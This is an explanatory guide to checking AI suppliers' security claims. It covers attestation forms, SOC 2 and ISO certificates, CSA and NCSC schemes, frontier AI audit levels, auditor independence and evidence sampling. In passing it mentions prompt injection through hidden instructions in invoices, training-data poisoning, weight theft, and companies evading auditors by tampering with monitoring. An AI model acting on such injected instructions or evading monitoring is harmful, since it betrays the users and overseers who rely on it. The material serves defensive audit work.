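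For AI products, the form left two large gaps. It did not cover model weights, training data or prompts, so a developer could sign it truthfully and still leave its weights poorly protected. Agencies also collected it from the producer of the finished product, not from the makers of its components. A federal hospital that bought the triage software would have received the supplier's signed form but nothing from the AI company whose model answers the patients.

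The producer also did not have to attach evidence. In January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of the forms against supporting documents and directed officials to publish the results, but President Trump withdrew those instructions that June. The main safeguard against a false form was therefore the risk of prosecution or a lawsuit.

### What a false statement can cost

Deliberately lying to a US federal agency can be a crime, and the form included a warning about this. Companies that sell to the government often have more to fear from the False Claims Act, a civil statute. If a company knowingly makes a false statement to get paid, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim.

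"Knowingly" here includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a chief executive who signs without asking the engineers any questions may be liable even without intending to deceive anyone. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. This matters for security claims because the company's own employees are the people most likely to know that a statement is false.

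In 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle the government's allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software and falsely claimed that the software met recognised cybersecurity standards. A former employee had brought the case. The settlement did not establish liability, and the dispute was not about the federal form, but the case shows that a general statement about following standards can lead to a costly settlement.

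The government still has to show that the statement was false and that it was material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision to pay. The form's wording could make falsity hard to prove. A producer with weak controls might argue that it had made a "good-faith effort" with its supply chain, though it would have less room to argue about whether it requires multi-factor login.

The False Claims Act protects public money, so a private hospital or insurer generally cannot rely on it for its own purchases. It would have to use its contract or ordinary misrepresentation law, so it has good reason to copy important statements from a supplier's website into the contract.

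California has gone further with SB 53, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Because a vague framework gives a regulator less to enforce, the law may also encourage companies to promise less.

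### Why OMB made the form optional

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). In it, Vought, OMB's director, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and adopt policies that match their risks. They can ask suppliers for a software bill of materials or keep using the form.

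SAFECode made the opposite complaint, that the form included too few of NIST's practices. It did not find the form especially burdensome, because a producer only had to state that it followed the practices, without compiling a document to prove it. One attestation was also valid for the whole government, and agencies did not need to use scarce expertise to write their own requirements.

The two sides may have had different companies in mind. SAFECode estimated the burden for organisations that already have a mature security programme. A small company without one would have had to build it, or admit to the gaps and write a plan to address them. That is a lot of work, but the form was meant to prompt it, so the burden is a weak argument against the form unless the work failed to improve security.

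Vought gives no evidence that the form diverted money from security, and SAFECode gives none that any producer improved because of it. If SAFECode is right that mature companies already met the requirements, most of the benefit would have come from weaker companies. The most direct evidence would be how many producers admitted to gaps and how many of them then closed those gaps. Without it, it is fair to call the form "unproven", but the tailored policies that agencies are now supposed to write are equally unproven.

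*Software De-Simplified* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the form as one of the few cybersecurity requirements that had been the same for contractors across all federal agencies. Suppliers now have to track what each agency, or even each contract, requires. Wiley Rein expected many agencies to keep using the form in the short term, and noted that an unfinished federal procurement rule on software security could change the requirements again.

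The change also affects liability. When the form was compulsory, the government could argue that it would not have used a product without the form. That argument is harder to make if the agency never asked for it. An agency that wants the protection can still request the form or write the same practices into its contract.

A private buyer can do this too. The hospital could ask its triage supplier to sign the federal form, along with statements on three subjects the form leaves out: who can change the system prompt, how the supplier tests new model versions, and what it knows about the model provider's security.

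### The UK's public pledge

The British government is trying to get companies to publish their self-assessments voluntarily. Organisations that join its *Software Security Ambassadors Scheme* pledge to promote the Software Security Code of Practice, which NCSC's self-assessment template is based on. Software suppliers also pledge that within one year they will appoint a senior person accountable for following the code, train the relevant teams, and publish either a completed self-assessment or verification by a third party.

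On 24 February 2026, the list of signatories contained two government bodies and 13 other organisations, including Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Accenture, Sage, Lloyds Banking Group and Santander. None of the 16 companies in the White House study was on the list. The scheme is therefore more likely to help a customer check an ordinary software supplier than a major model provider. The code also does not deal with AI-specific attacks.

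The UK government's list does not show which signatories have published an assessment. It also does not show which joined as suppliers, who promised to publish one, and which joined as buyers or advisers. A customer has to check each company's website or ask. A company that signed in early 2026 was still within its one-year deadline at the beginning of December, so a missing assessment was not yet a broken promise. The pledge states no penalty for missing the deadline, although breaking a public promise could be embarrassing.

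When a company publishes its assessment, the gaps it reports may be the most useful part. According to the pledge, companies publish "to demonstrate compliance", which gives suppliers a reason to present a perfect record. Yet the UK government expects that implementing the code will take time and may reveal problems. A supplier that reports meeting 38 of the template's 43 claims, and explains the other five, gives its customers something to follow up. If it reports meeting all 43, with a sentence of evidence for each, the customer should pick a few and ask for the underlying records.

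### How to read a statement

Suppose the hospital's triage supplier says on its website, "We develop our AI products in line with the NCSC guidelines." The hospital can examine this claim in six steps.

1. Establish the scope. The hospital needs to know which product and version the supplier means, and which edition of which guidelines. It should also ask whether the statement includes the model behind the external API. If the supplier means only its own code, the sentence covers nothing that happens at the AI company.

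2. Find the date. The supplier may have written the sentence before it added AI to the product, or before it changed model providers. If the page has no date, the hospital should ask when someone last checked that the statement was true, and what has changed since then.

3. Find out who stands behind it. A marketing team may have written the website. The hospital should ask for a signature from someone with authority to bind the company, and for the name of the person who confirmed the technical facts. These will often be two different people.

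4. Look for exceptions. Phrases such as "in line with", "where appropriate" and "we may" leave room for a supplier to skip a practice without making the statement false. The hospital can ask for a list of every guideline the supplier does not follow or considers not applicable, with a reason for each. An empty list is possible, but the hospital should then test some of the hardest items, such as whether the supplier has an alternative to its current model provider.

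5. Ask what evidence exists. The supplier does not have to hand over everything at this stage. It can name the documents that support each claim, give their dates and say who may see them. A supplier that can immediately name a threat model from March and a red-team report from June has probably done some of the work. One that offers to "prepare something" may not have, and the hospital should treat the new document as a further statement by the supplier.

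6. Work out what happens if the statement is false. A sentence on a website may give the hospital little protection, especially if the contract states that the supplier makes no promises outside it. The hospital can put the statement in the contract, require the supplier to report any change that makes it untrue, and reserve the right to end the contract if it was false when the supplier signed it.

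After these questions, the supplier might replace its sentence with a much narrower statement. Its chief technology officer could sign a statement, dated 1 December 2026, that version 4 of the triage product follows 14 of the 17 entries in NCSC's 2023 guidelines. The officer could also list the three exceptions and acknowledge that the supplier has no evidence about who can copy the model provider's weights. An auditor could start checking this statement immediately, although it would look less impressive on a website.

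## Choosing an independent audit or certificate

The triage supplier's new statement is dated and signed and lists three exceptions, so an outside assessor can test it. The hospital now has to decide what kind of assessment to ask for. Assessors sell several kinds, but most of these predate products built on large language models, and none follows NCSC's 2023 guidelines entry by entry.

### SOC 2 reports

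To reassure its customers, a software company will often send them a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a group of examinations that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced in 2011. An independent accountant examines the company's controls (the rules, routines and technical safeguards that protect its service) and writes an opinion on them.

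A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. For example, the triage supplier requires a second engineer to approve every prompt change. A type 1 report could show that this rule existed on 1 June and was sensible, but only a type 2 report could show whether engineers followed it from January to June.

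In a SOC 2 examination, the company sets part of the standard itself. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the accountant judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments. The AICPA supplies criteria covering security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. If the triage supplier has never promised its customers anything about prompt injection, the accountant may not test for it.

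The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, and AICPA last revised the guidance on them in 2022 (arc42, *SOC 2*). In October 2026, AICPA opened a consultation on new criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), and it will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to cover technologies such as AI. Until the new version is in place, a buyer should assume that a SOC 2 report covers a company's AI work only where the report specifically mentions it.

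AICPA restricts these reports to readers who know enough about the service to interpret them, including prospective customers. So the hospital can ask its supplier for the report, but probably won't find it online. It should also check whether the report leaves out the supplier's own suppliers, which the rules allow.

The quality of the reports varies. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described software vendors that promise a report within weeks or even hours and refer customers to networks of accounting firms. Accountants interviewed for the article had seen reports from different companies that were identical apart from the logo. These accountants compete with the firms that work this way, so they have a commercial reason to complain.

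In March, an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that the compliance start-up Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors, who approved them without proper checks. The allegations covered ISO 27001 as well as SOC 2, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve disputes parts of them, and Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* notes that nobody can tell how common such practices are.

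AICPA has since tightened its peer reviews, in which accountants check each other's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who suspects a problem may now compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for every client, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work doesn't meet professional standards. From 1 June, AICPA also planned to contact reviewers early in their reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

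A buyer can do a simple version of this check by asking for the accounting firm's latest peer review, then reading the audit report to see whether it describes the supplier's actual product and whether the accountant did more than ask the staff questions.

### ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and its current edition dates from 2022. A certified company has a system for finding its security risks, choosing controls and checking that they work. It must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. A buyer should ask for this statement as well as the certificate, which is usually a page or two and doesn't list the auditor's tests.

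ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It covers matters that ISO/IEC 27001 does not, such as where training data came from and how an AI system might affect people. But security is only one of its topics, along with others such as fairness and safety. An auditor can certify a company's AI management without testing how its models withstand attacks.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. The triage supplier can't earn it because it applies only to certifiers, so a mention of it on a supplier's website is easy to misread. The hospital can ask whether the body that certified the supplier meets ISO/IEC 42006, and who verified this.

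Both ISO certificates are mainly about management. They can show that a company has and follows a process for deciding how to protect its model weights, but the company has a lot of freedom in what it decides.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, has written a more specific set of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Companies can publish an assessment against the matrix through the CSA's STAR for AI programme. They can enter at the first level by answering a questionnaire about themselves, so a buyer has to check the level of a listing to know whether an outsider assessed the company.

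The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (22 June 2026) shows how closely an assessor can examine an AI company. For each model in a sample, the assessor looks for a threat model, adversarial test results and records of open-source components. The assessor also checks that the company signs its model files, validates them before deployment, logs all API activity and reviews the logs.

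CSA expects companies to have an independent assessment at least once a year. It tells assessors to collect any existing SOC 2 type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports and confirm that those reports covered the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The hospital could make the same check on any report it receives.

CSA calls a company a "model provider" if it develops, trains and distributes models, whether or not it also runs them for others. The triage supplier does not train its own model, so an assessor would have to use the guidance for a different role.

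### NCSC's test facilities

Cyber Resilience Test Facilities are laboratories that NCSC has approved to assess products using Principles Based Assurance. Infinum's *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities* reports that the UK has only four, including Infinum's subsidiary AMR CyberSecurity.

The facilities examine how well a connected product resists attacks through its public connections, such as the internet. They assess the claims about secure development and the product's own features, including how it controls access, protects sensitive data and logs security events. NCSC does not ask them to judge how well the product performs its intended function, so they do not assess whether the triage software gives good medical advice.

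*Strengthening cross domain product assurance*, by the security company NCC Group, describes an assessment that took several months. Becrypt (2026) announced in February that a facility had "successfully evaluated" its operating system, which is not an AI product. Principles Based Assurance has no pass mark, so a buyer who sees the phrase "successfully evaluated" should ask for the list of remaining risks.

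NCSC lets a developer reuse a facility's earlier assessment of its development practices when it submits another product, which could save a supplier with several products considerable work. NCSC's claims date from April 2025, and it planned to review them every autumn and publish any new version the following February. A buyer should therefore check which version the facility used.

### How far each scheme answers the guidelines

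The table below compares six of NCSC's requests with what each scheme normally examines. "Partly" usually means an assessor looks at the general practice but may never consider its AI-specific version. The CSA column refers to CSA's auditing guidelines for companies that train models.

| Guideline request | SOC 2 type 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | CSA's AI Controls Matrix | NCSC test facility |
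|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Partly: general risk assessment | Partly: general risk assessment | Partly: AI risks, but not mainly attacks | Covered | Covered |
| Training-data provenance | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Protection of model weights | Partly: access controls, if the weights are in scope | Partly: access controls, if the weights are in scope | Partly: as one risk to manage | Covered | Partly: if the facility treats weights as sensitive data |
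| Security testing before release | Partly: tests of changes | Partly: ordinary security tests | Partly: tests that the system works as intended | Covered, including attacks on the model | Partly: no claim specific to AI attacks |
| Logging of inputs | Partly: security events | Partly: security events | Partly: the company decides what to record | Covered for API activity; ask whether logs keep the inputs | Partly: security events |
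| Supplier checks | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly: third-party components |

CSA's matrix fits the guidelines best, but "covered" means only that the assessor is supposed to examine a topic. A careful SOC 2 accountant could give the hospital better evidence than a careless assessor with a better list. The hospital can also ask an assessor to add AI-specific claims to a general scheme. For example, NCSC's test facilities already check that a product validates its input, and a facility could extend this check to prompt injection.

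AICPA is also working on a certification specifically for AI, which it announced in October 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Business risk differs from secure development, so a buyer should compare the certification's criteria with the guidelines before accepting it.

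### Four levels of confidence

Two honest auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference in audits of companies that build the most capable models. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
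|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions through an API, some internal documents and key staff | Obvious gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, log samples, incident records and staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
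| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and major training runs the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

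AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that tries to deceive the auditor. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and some professions would not call the result an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It might repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use.

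When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, a few companies had taken part in AAL-1 pilots. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought they might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. A company that advertises a "treaty-grade" audit in December 2026 should therefore face close questioning.

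Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models, meaning models no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit provides, not which risks it covers. An AAL-1 auditor may spend most of its time testing whether a model can help someone write malware, and Larkfield's insurer would then learn little about who can copy the weights. The insurer should ask for an audit that includes information security, one of the four areas of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover.

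### How a true finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

An accurate audit can mislead a customer if it covers only the developer's best-controlled product. AI companies run many systems at once, including research models, early versions for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. Suppose Larkfield, an insurer, uses a specially adapted model that has weaker filters than the provider's famous chatbot and is run by a different team. If the provider commissions an audit of the chatbot and the auditor finds excellent controls, Larkfield would be wrong to rely on that finding for the model it uses.

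An audit can also cover the public interface and miss the systems behind it. A provider might require strong authentication for its API, limit each customer's requests and watch for abuse, while leaving its training systems or stored weights poorly protected. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the API's protections. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and think there have probably been other, undisclosed cases.

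A product can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently once a developer lets it read files, call other software and work through a long series of steps. Someone therefore has to test the finished product. In Larkfield's case, the provider's auditor may never have tested the model on repair invoices with hidden instructions, because Larkfield built the part that handles invoices.

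The auditor may have tested a setup that customers never use, with a different system prompt, filter or connected tool. An auditor should confirm that the test version matches the live product. Even then, findings can quickly become outdated when the company changes it.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This makes sense for a frontier developer but would be excessive for a small application builder with one product. For most buyers, a list of what the auditor left out and why is more realistic. A good report distinguishes between what the auditor had no time to examine and what the company refused to show.

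### Objections to outside audits

The main argument for outside audits is that an auditor can read sensitive documents in private and publish only a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues support this with examples from finance, aviation and other industries. They don't have much evidence that audits have made AI companies more secure, because few such audits have taken place. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could benefit from more demand for audits.

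The most obvious objection is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A contract can make the fee independent of the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be gentle. Brundage and colleagues therefore want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that break this link, and at AAL-3 they would not let the audited company pay at all. For audits under the current model, they suggest several safeguards:

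- The lead auditor owns no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- The auditing firm keeps its audits separate from any consulting and does not depend on one client for much of its income.
- People who move between the company and the auditor, in either direction, wait for a set period before working on an audit.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

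A second problem is the shortage of qualified people, which makes these rules hard to follow. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist firm could easily exceed this, and many of the people who understand the technology own shares in one of them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor. They also propose an accreditation programme, partly to train academics as auditors, and teams that combine large accounting or security firms with AI specialists. Training takes time, though, so a law that required audits immediately could lead to many bad ones.

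An auditor with copies of a company's security documents, or a connection to its weights, is another target for thieves. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, using monitored laptops or dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The risk is a better argument for controlling access than for refusing it entirely. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

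The objection about box-ticking has the most evidence behind it, given the AICPA's concern about identical SOC 2 work. Companies that know exactly what an auditor will check can prepare for that and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, keep some of them secret and widen the audit when they find something suspicious. But giving auditors more freedom makes their results harder to compare and makes it easier for a company to find a less demanding auditor.

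One proposal is to create an organisation that audits the auditors. It would set standards, repeat some audits with a different team and withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. It would be modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI body would need legislation to have real power. In the meantime, a buyer can ask whether an auditor follows AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations that requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest.

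These objections don't make self-attestation more reliable, but they are good reasons to focus less on whether an audit took place and more on who the auditors were, what they saw and who could have dismissed them.

### Choosing by stakes, cost and access

The amount of evidence a buyer asks for should depend on how much harm a security failure could do. For a tool that suggests recipes and holds no sensitive data, a signed self-assessment and perhaps an existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate are probably enough, since an audit might cost more than any damage it prevented.

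The hospital needs more, so it could ask its triage supplier for a SOC 2 type 2 report that covers the triage product, and for an outside test that includes prompt injection. If the supplier has only a type 1 report because it is new, the hospital could accept that for a trial with invented patients and require a type 2 report before real patients use the software. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would also be useful, but it would not replace the test.

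For the model behind the product, the choice depends mostly on access. Neither the hospital nor Larkfield's insurer can send auditors into an AI company that does not want them, and few individual customers would pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit even if the company allowed it. The hospital and the insurer can ask for an existing report, or for a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. A group of hospitals or insurers could also ask together. A government has more influence because it can refuse to buy a model for health or defence without an audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

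Before paying for anything, the buyer should get the developer's written agreement on what the assessor may see. If the triage supplier will open its logs but its model provider will share nothing, a certificate would cover only the part of the supplier's business that was never in doubt, and the hospital's money would be better spent on testing the triage product thoroughly.

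## Gathering and testing evidence inside the developer

Suppose several hospitals jointly request an audit, and the AI company behind the triage software agrees to admit an auditor. The auditor must check whether the company does what it claims, mostly from records the company made itself. Financial auditors have the same problem with a company's accounts, so their rules on evidence are a useful guide. For records that only an AI developer keeps, such as logs of training runs, the auditor can follow the detailed steps the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has published for companies that train models.

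### Scope, inventory and documents

The auditor first writes down which claims, systems and dates the audit covers. For the hospitals, the audit might cover every version of the model that answered triage requests between 1 January and 30 June, plus the systems that train, store and run it. Brundage and colleagues would also include models that only the company's own staff use.

Next, the auditor needs a list of every model and system in scope. ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, so a company that follows the standard should have one ready. CSA tells auditors to take the list of models from the company's model registry, a database of its models and their versions, and compare it with training logs and deployment systems. The list should include any versions the company has fine-tuned.

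The auditor then requests documents, which should include both policies and the records staff create when following them, because a policy shows only what managers intended. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), original documents are generally more reliable than copies, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. The auditor should therefore watch an engineer export the change records instead of accepting a spreadsheet by email. Keeping the query used for the export also helps, because a badly written query can omit records without anyone noticing. CSA similarly recommends that the auditor read the script used to generate a list of who can change a model.

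Booth and colleagues want developers to set up their tools to produce evidence automatically. A log entry that a tool creates during a release is better evidence than a form someone fills in the week before an audit.

### Interviews, observation and repeated checks

After obtaining the documents, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work, samples records and repeats some of the company's checks. The table below applies the PCAOB's main kinds of evidence to an AI developer.

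| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | An engineer describes the last model release | How staff understand the process, and where they work around it | That the process works |
| Observation | The auditor watches a release | That staff can follow the process | What they do when nobody is watching |
| Inspection | The auditor reads the approval for a past release | That someone recorded an approval, and when | How carefully the approver looked |
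| Confirmation | An outside testing firm writes directly to the auditor about its work | That an outsider supports the company's account | Anything the outsider doesn't know |
| Reperformance | The auditor repeats a security test on a stored model version | Whether the test gives the reported result | Whether the company ran it before release |

Interviews are most useful when the auditor talks to the people who do the work and asks about a particular occasion. Asking "What happened with the release on 12 May?" produces details that the auditor can look up, while "How do you approve releases?" tends to produce a summary of the policy. The PCAOB does not accept interviews alone as proof that a control works, and warns that more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. If ten engineers say that every release gets a security test, the auditor still needs to see the test reports.

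If an engineer says that two people approve every release but the log shows only one approval for some releases, the auditor has to find out why. The log may be incomplete, the rule may have changed, or the engineer may have described the policy from memory.

Repeating a check is harder with AI than with financial accounts. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a repeated test may give a slightly different score even if the company reported its result honestly. The auditor and the company should agree on how large a difference is acceptable before the auditor runs the test.

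Auditors can also attempt actions that the company's controls should prevent. CSA asks them to test whether unauthorised staff can start retraining a model or change its parameters. To test monitoring systems, it suggests creating a fault, such as a model file that doesn't match its record, and checking whether the right team receives an alert. Both tests need the company's permission and a safe place to run them.

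### Evidence for five claims

The following claims cover AI-specific practices that ordinary software audits can miss. The failures are examples of what an auditor should look for, and nobody has published figures on how common they are.

**The developer knows where its training data came from and when it obtained it.** A verifier can check this by requesting a register that gives each dataset's source, date and version, and any changes the developer made to it. For public data, ETSI requires developers to document the source of the data and how they obtained it. It also recommends recording each web page's URL and the time of collection, so that a developer can work out whether a reported poisoning attack affected its data.

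The auditor can test the register by picking random items from the files used in a training run and tracing each one to its source. Sampling from the files matters because a sample from the register would miss any unregistered data. The auditor can also name a web page and a range of dates, suppose that an attacker poisoned the page during that period, and ask the company to find out whether the model was trained on it.

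A typical failure is a single entry such as "web data, 2024" for millions of pages. Missing information can be acceptable if the register shows which data have unknown origins, as Booth and colleagues ask.

To check that only approved people and systems can reach the model weights, the auditor should request the access list for every place the company keeps weights, the approvals behind it, and the log of who used that access. The list should include software, since an automated training or deployment system may be able to copy the weights. It should also include administrators who can't open the files but could give themselves permission.

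An auditor can compare the list of people with access to the model weights against staff records, looking for people who have left or changed jobs. The auditor can also try to open a weights file from an ordinary engineer's account. Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access, where people use the model through other software and never handle the file, and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access. If a company claims to do this, the auditor should ask how staff repair a damaged file, because the repair procedure may be an exception the company forgot to mention.

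A typical failure is that the developer protects its model registry but leaves a copy of the weights unprotected somewhere else. For example, an engineer may have left a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, in a shared folder.

A verifier can check whether training systems are separate from production systems by requesting network diagrams, lists of cloud accounts, permission settings and approvals for moving models into production. ETSI requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls to keep them separate, and allows non-public training data only in those environments.

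CSA asks auditors to ensure that nobody has access to both raw training data and production models, so the auditor can compare the lists of staff with access to each environment. With the company's permission, the auditor can also try to connect from a training machine to a production database. To test whether customers' data leaks from production into development, the auditor could send an invented patient with a very unusual name through the live triage service, then search the development systems for that name a few weeks later.

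Typically, a developer fails this check because an automated script uses the same password in development and production, or because an engineer copied real patients' requests into a development system to investigate a fault and never deleted them. CSA allows developers to use production data outside production, but only with authorisation and after removing or protecting sensitive details.

To check that the developer completes security tests before each release, the auditor needs the test report, the release approval and the deployment log. All three should name the same model version. Booth and colleagues advise developers to retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a new data source, so one report for the original model isn't enough.

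An auditor can check whether a version was tested before customers used it by comparing the time testing finished with the time of the first customer request to that version. The two times often come from different systems, so the auditor should also check their clocks and time zones. An error of a few hours could make a late test look early. CSA includes clock synchronisation in its guidelines.

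Larkfield's mistake, finishing a test four days after switching to a new version, would be easy to find this way. It is harder to notice when the company tests a version, fine-tunes it again to fix a problem, and releases the result under the old report. The dates look right, but nobody has tested the version that customers use. Emergency releases need a separate check because CSA accepts approval after the event in a true emergency, but expects the company to document the reason and check the change afterwards.

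**The developer logs every change to its system prompts.** ETSI only recommends this log, but it requires developers to keep an audit trail of how they manage models, datasets and prompts. On a plain reading, a developer could meet the standard with a rough history of its prompts, but not without any history.

The auditor should request the prompt's version history, with the author, time, reason and approval for each change. The auditor can then compare the prompt in the live product with the last approved version, character by character, and ask the company to produce the exact prompt it used on each of ten randomly chosen dates. Investigators would need the same information if patients received dangerous advice on one of those dates.

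A typical failure is a second way to change the prompt. For example, engineers may keep the prompt in a version-controlled file and approve every edit, while a product manager can override it from a settings page that keeps no history. The hospital could run this test on its triage supplier without help from the AI company, because the supplier writes its own prompt.

### How many records to sample

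Suppose the AI company has 1,000 release records for the period, including small updates, and the auditor can't read them all. If 5% of the records lack a security test, a randomly chosen record has a 95% chance of having one. The chance that 59 randomly chosen records all have tests is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.85%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one record without a test.

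The necessary sample grows quickly as the failures become rarer:

| Share of records without a test | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An auditor who checks 30 prompt changes, as in the first example of an independent audit, would probably notice if 10% of all changes had no approval. If only 5% had no approval, the auditor would miss the problem about one time in five.

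If all 59 records include a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of releases went untested. That would still allow for 49 untested releases out of 1,000.

If one of the 59 lacks a test, the best estimate of the failure rate is about 1.7%, but the upper limit is much higher. To find it, the auditor looks for the rate *p* at which a sample of 59 would contain one failure or none only 5% of the time:

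(1 − *p*)^59 + 59*p*(1 − *p*)^58 = 0.05

The answer is about 7.8%. If the hospitals and the company had agreed on a maximum of 5%, the sample would no longer show that the company meets it. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still show that the company meets the 5% limit needs to plan for 93 records. Adding records after an unwelcome result and stopping once the figure improves would make the company look better than the evidence justifies.

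These calculations work only if the auditor chooses the records at random. PCAOB does not allow auditors to apply results from hand-picked items to all the records. But CSA tells auditors to include different kinds of releases, such as major changes and emergency fixes. The auditor can follow both by drawing 59 records at random and then examining every emergency release as a separate group with its own result.

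The company should finalize the list of records before the auditor samples from it, and the auditor should generate the random numbers used to select the sample. If the company can't find a selected record, the auditor should count that as a failure rather than choose a replacement, because otherwise the company would benefit from losing records it didn't want to show.

An auditor needs a smaller sample for a small developer. If the triage supplier has only 80 release records and four lack a test, checking 42 at random gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, though it may be simpler to check all 80. Software can also check a complete list of any length for missing test reports, which leaves the auditor more time to read a sample and judge the quality of the tests.

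### When the list is incomplete

A random sample can represent only the list it came from. Suppose the AI company released 400 model versions last year, counting internal releases. It registered and tested 340 of them. Research teams released the other 60 to their colleagues without registering or testing them, so 15% of the versions went untested. An auditor would find no untested versions in a random sample of 59 from the registry, or even by checking all 340.

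The auditor has to test whether the developer's registry of models is complete, using records kept for other purposes. Computing bills are a good place to start, because training a large model is expensive and cloud companies record the computing time they charge for. The auditor picks large blocks of computing time from the bill, asks which model each one produced, and looks for that model in the registry. If the bill shows 900,000 hours of chip time and the registered models account for 700,000, the developer has to explain the other 200,000. Failed experiments or customer requests may have used some of those hours, and the rest may have gone to models missing from the registry.

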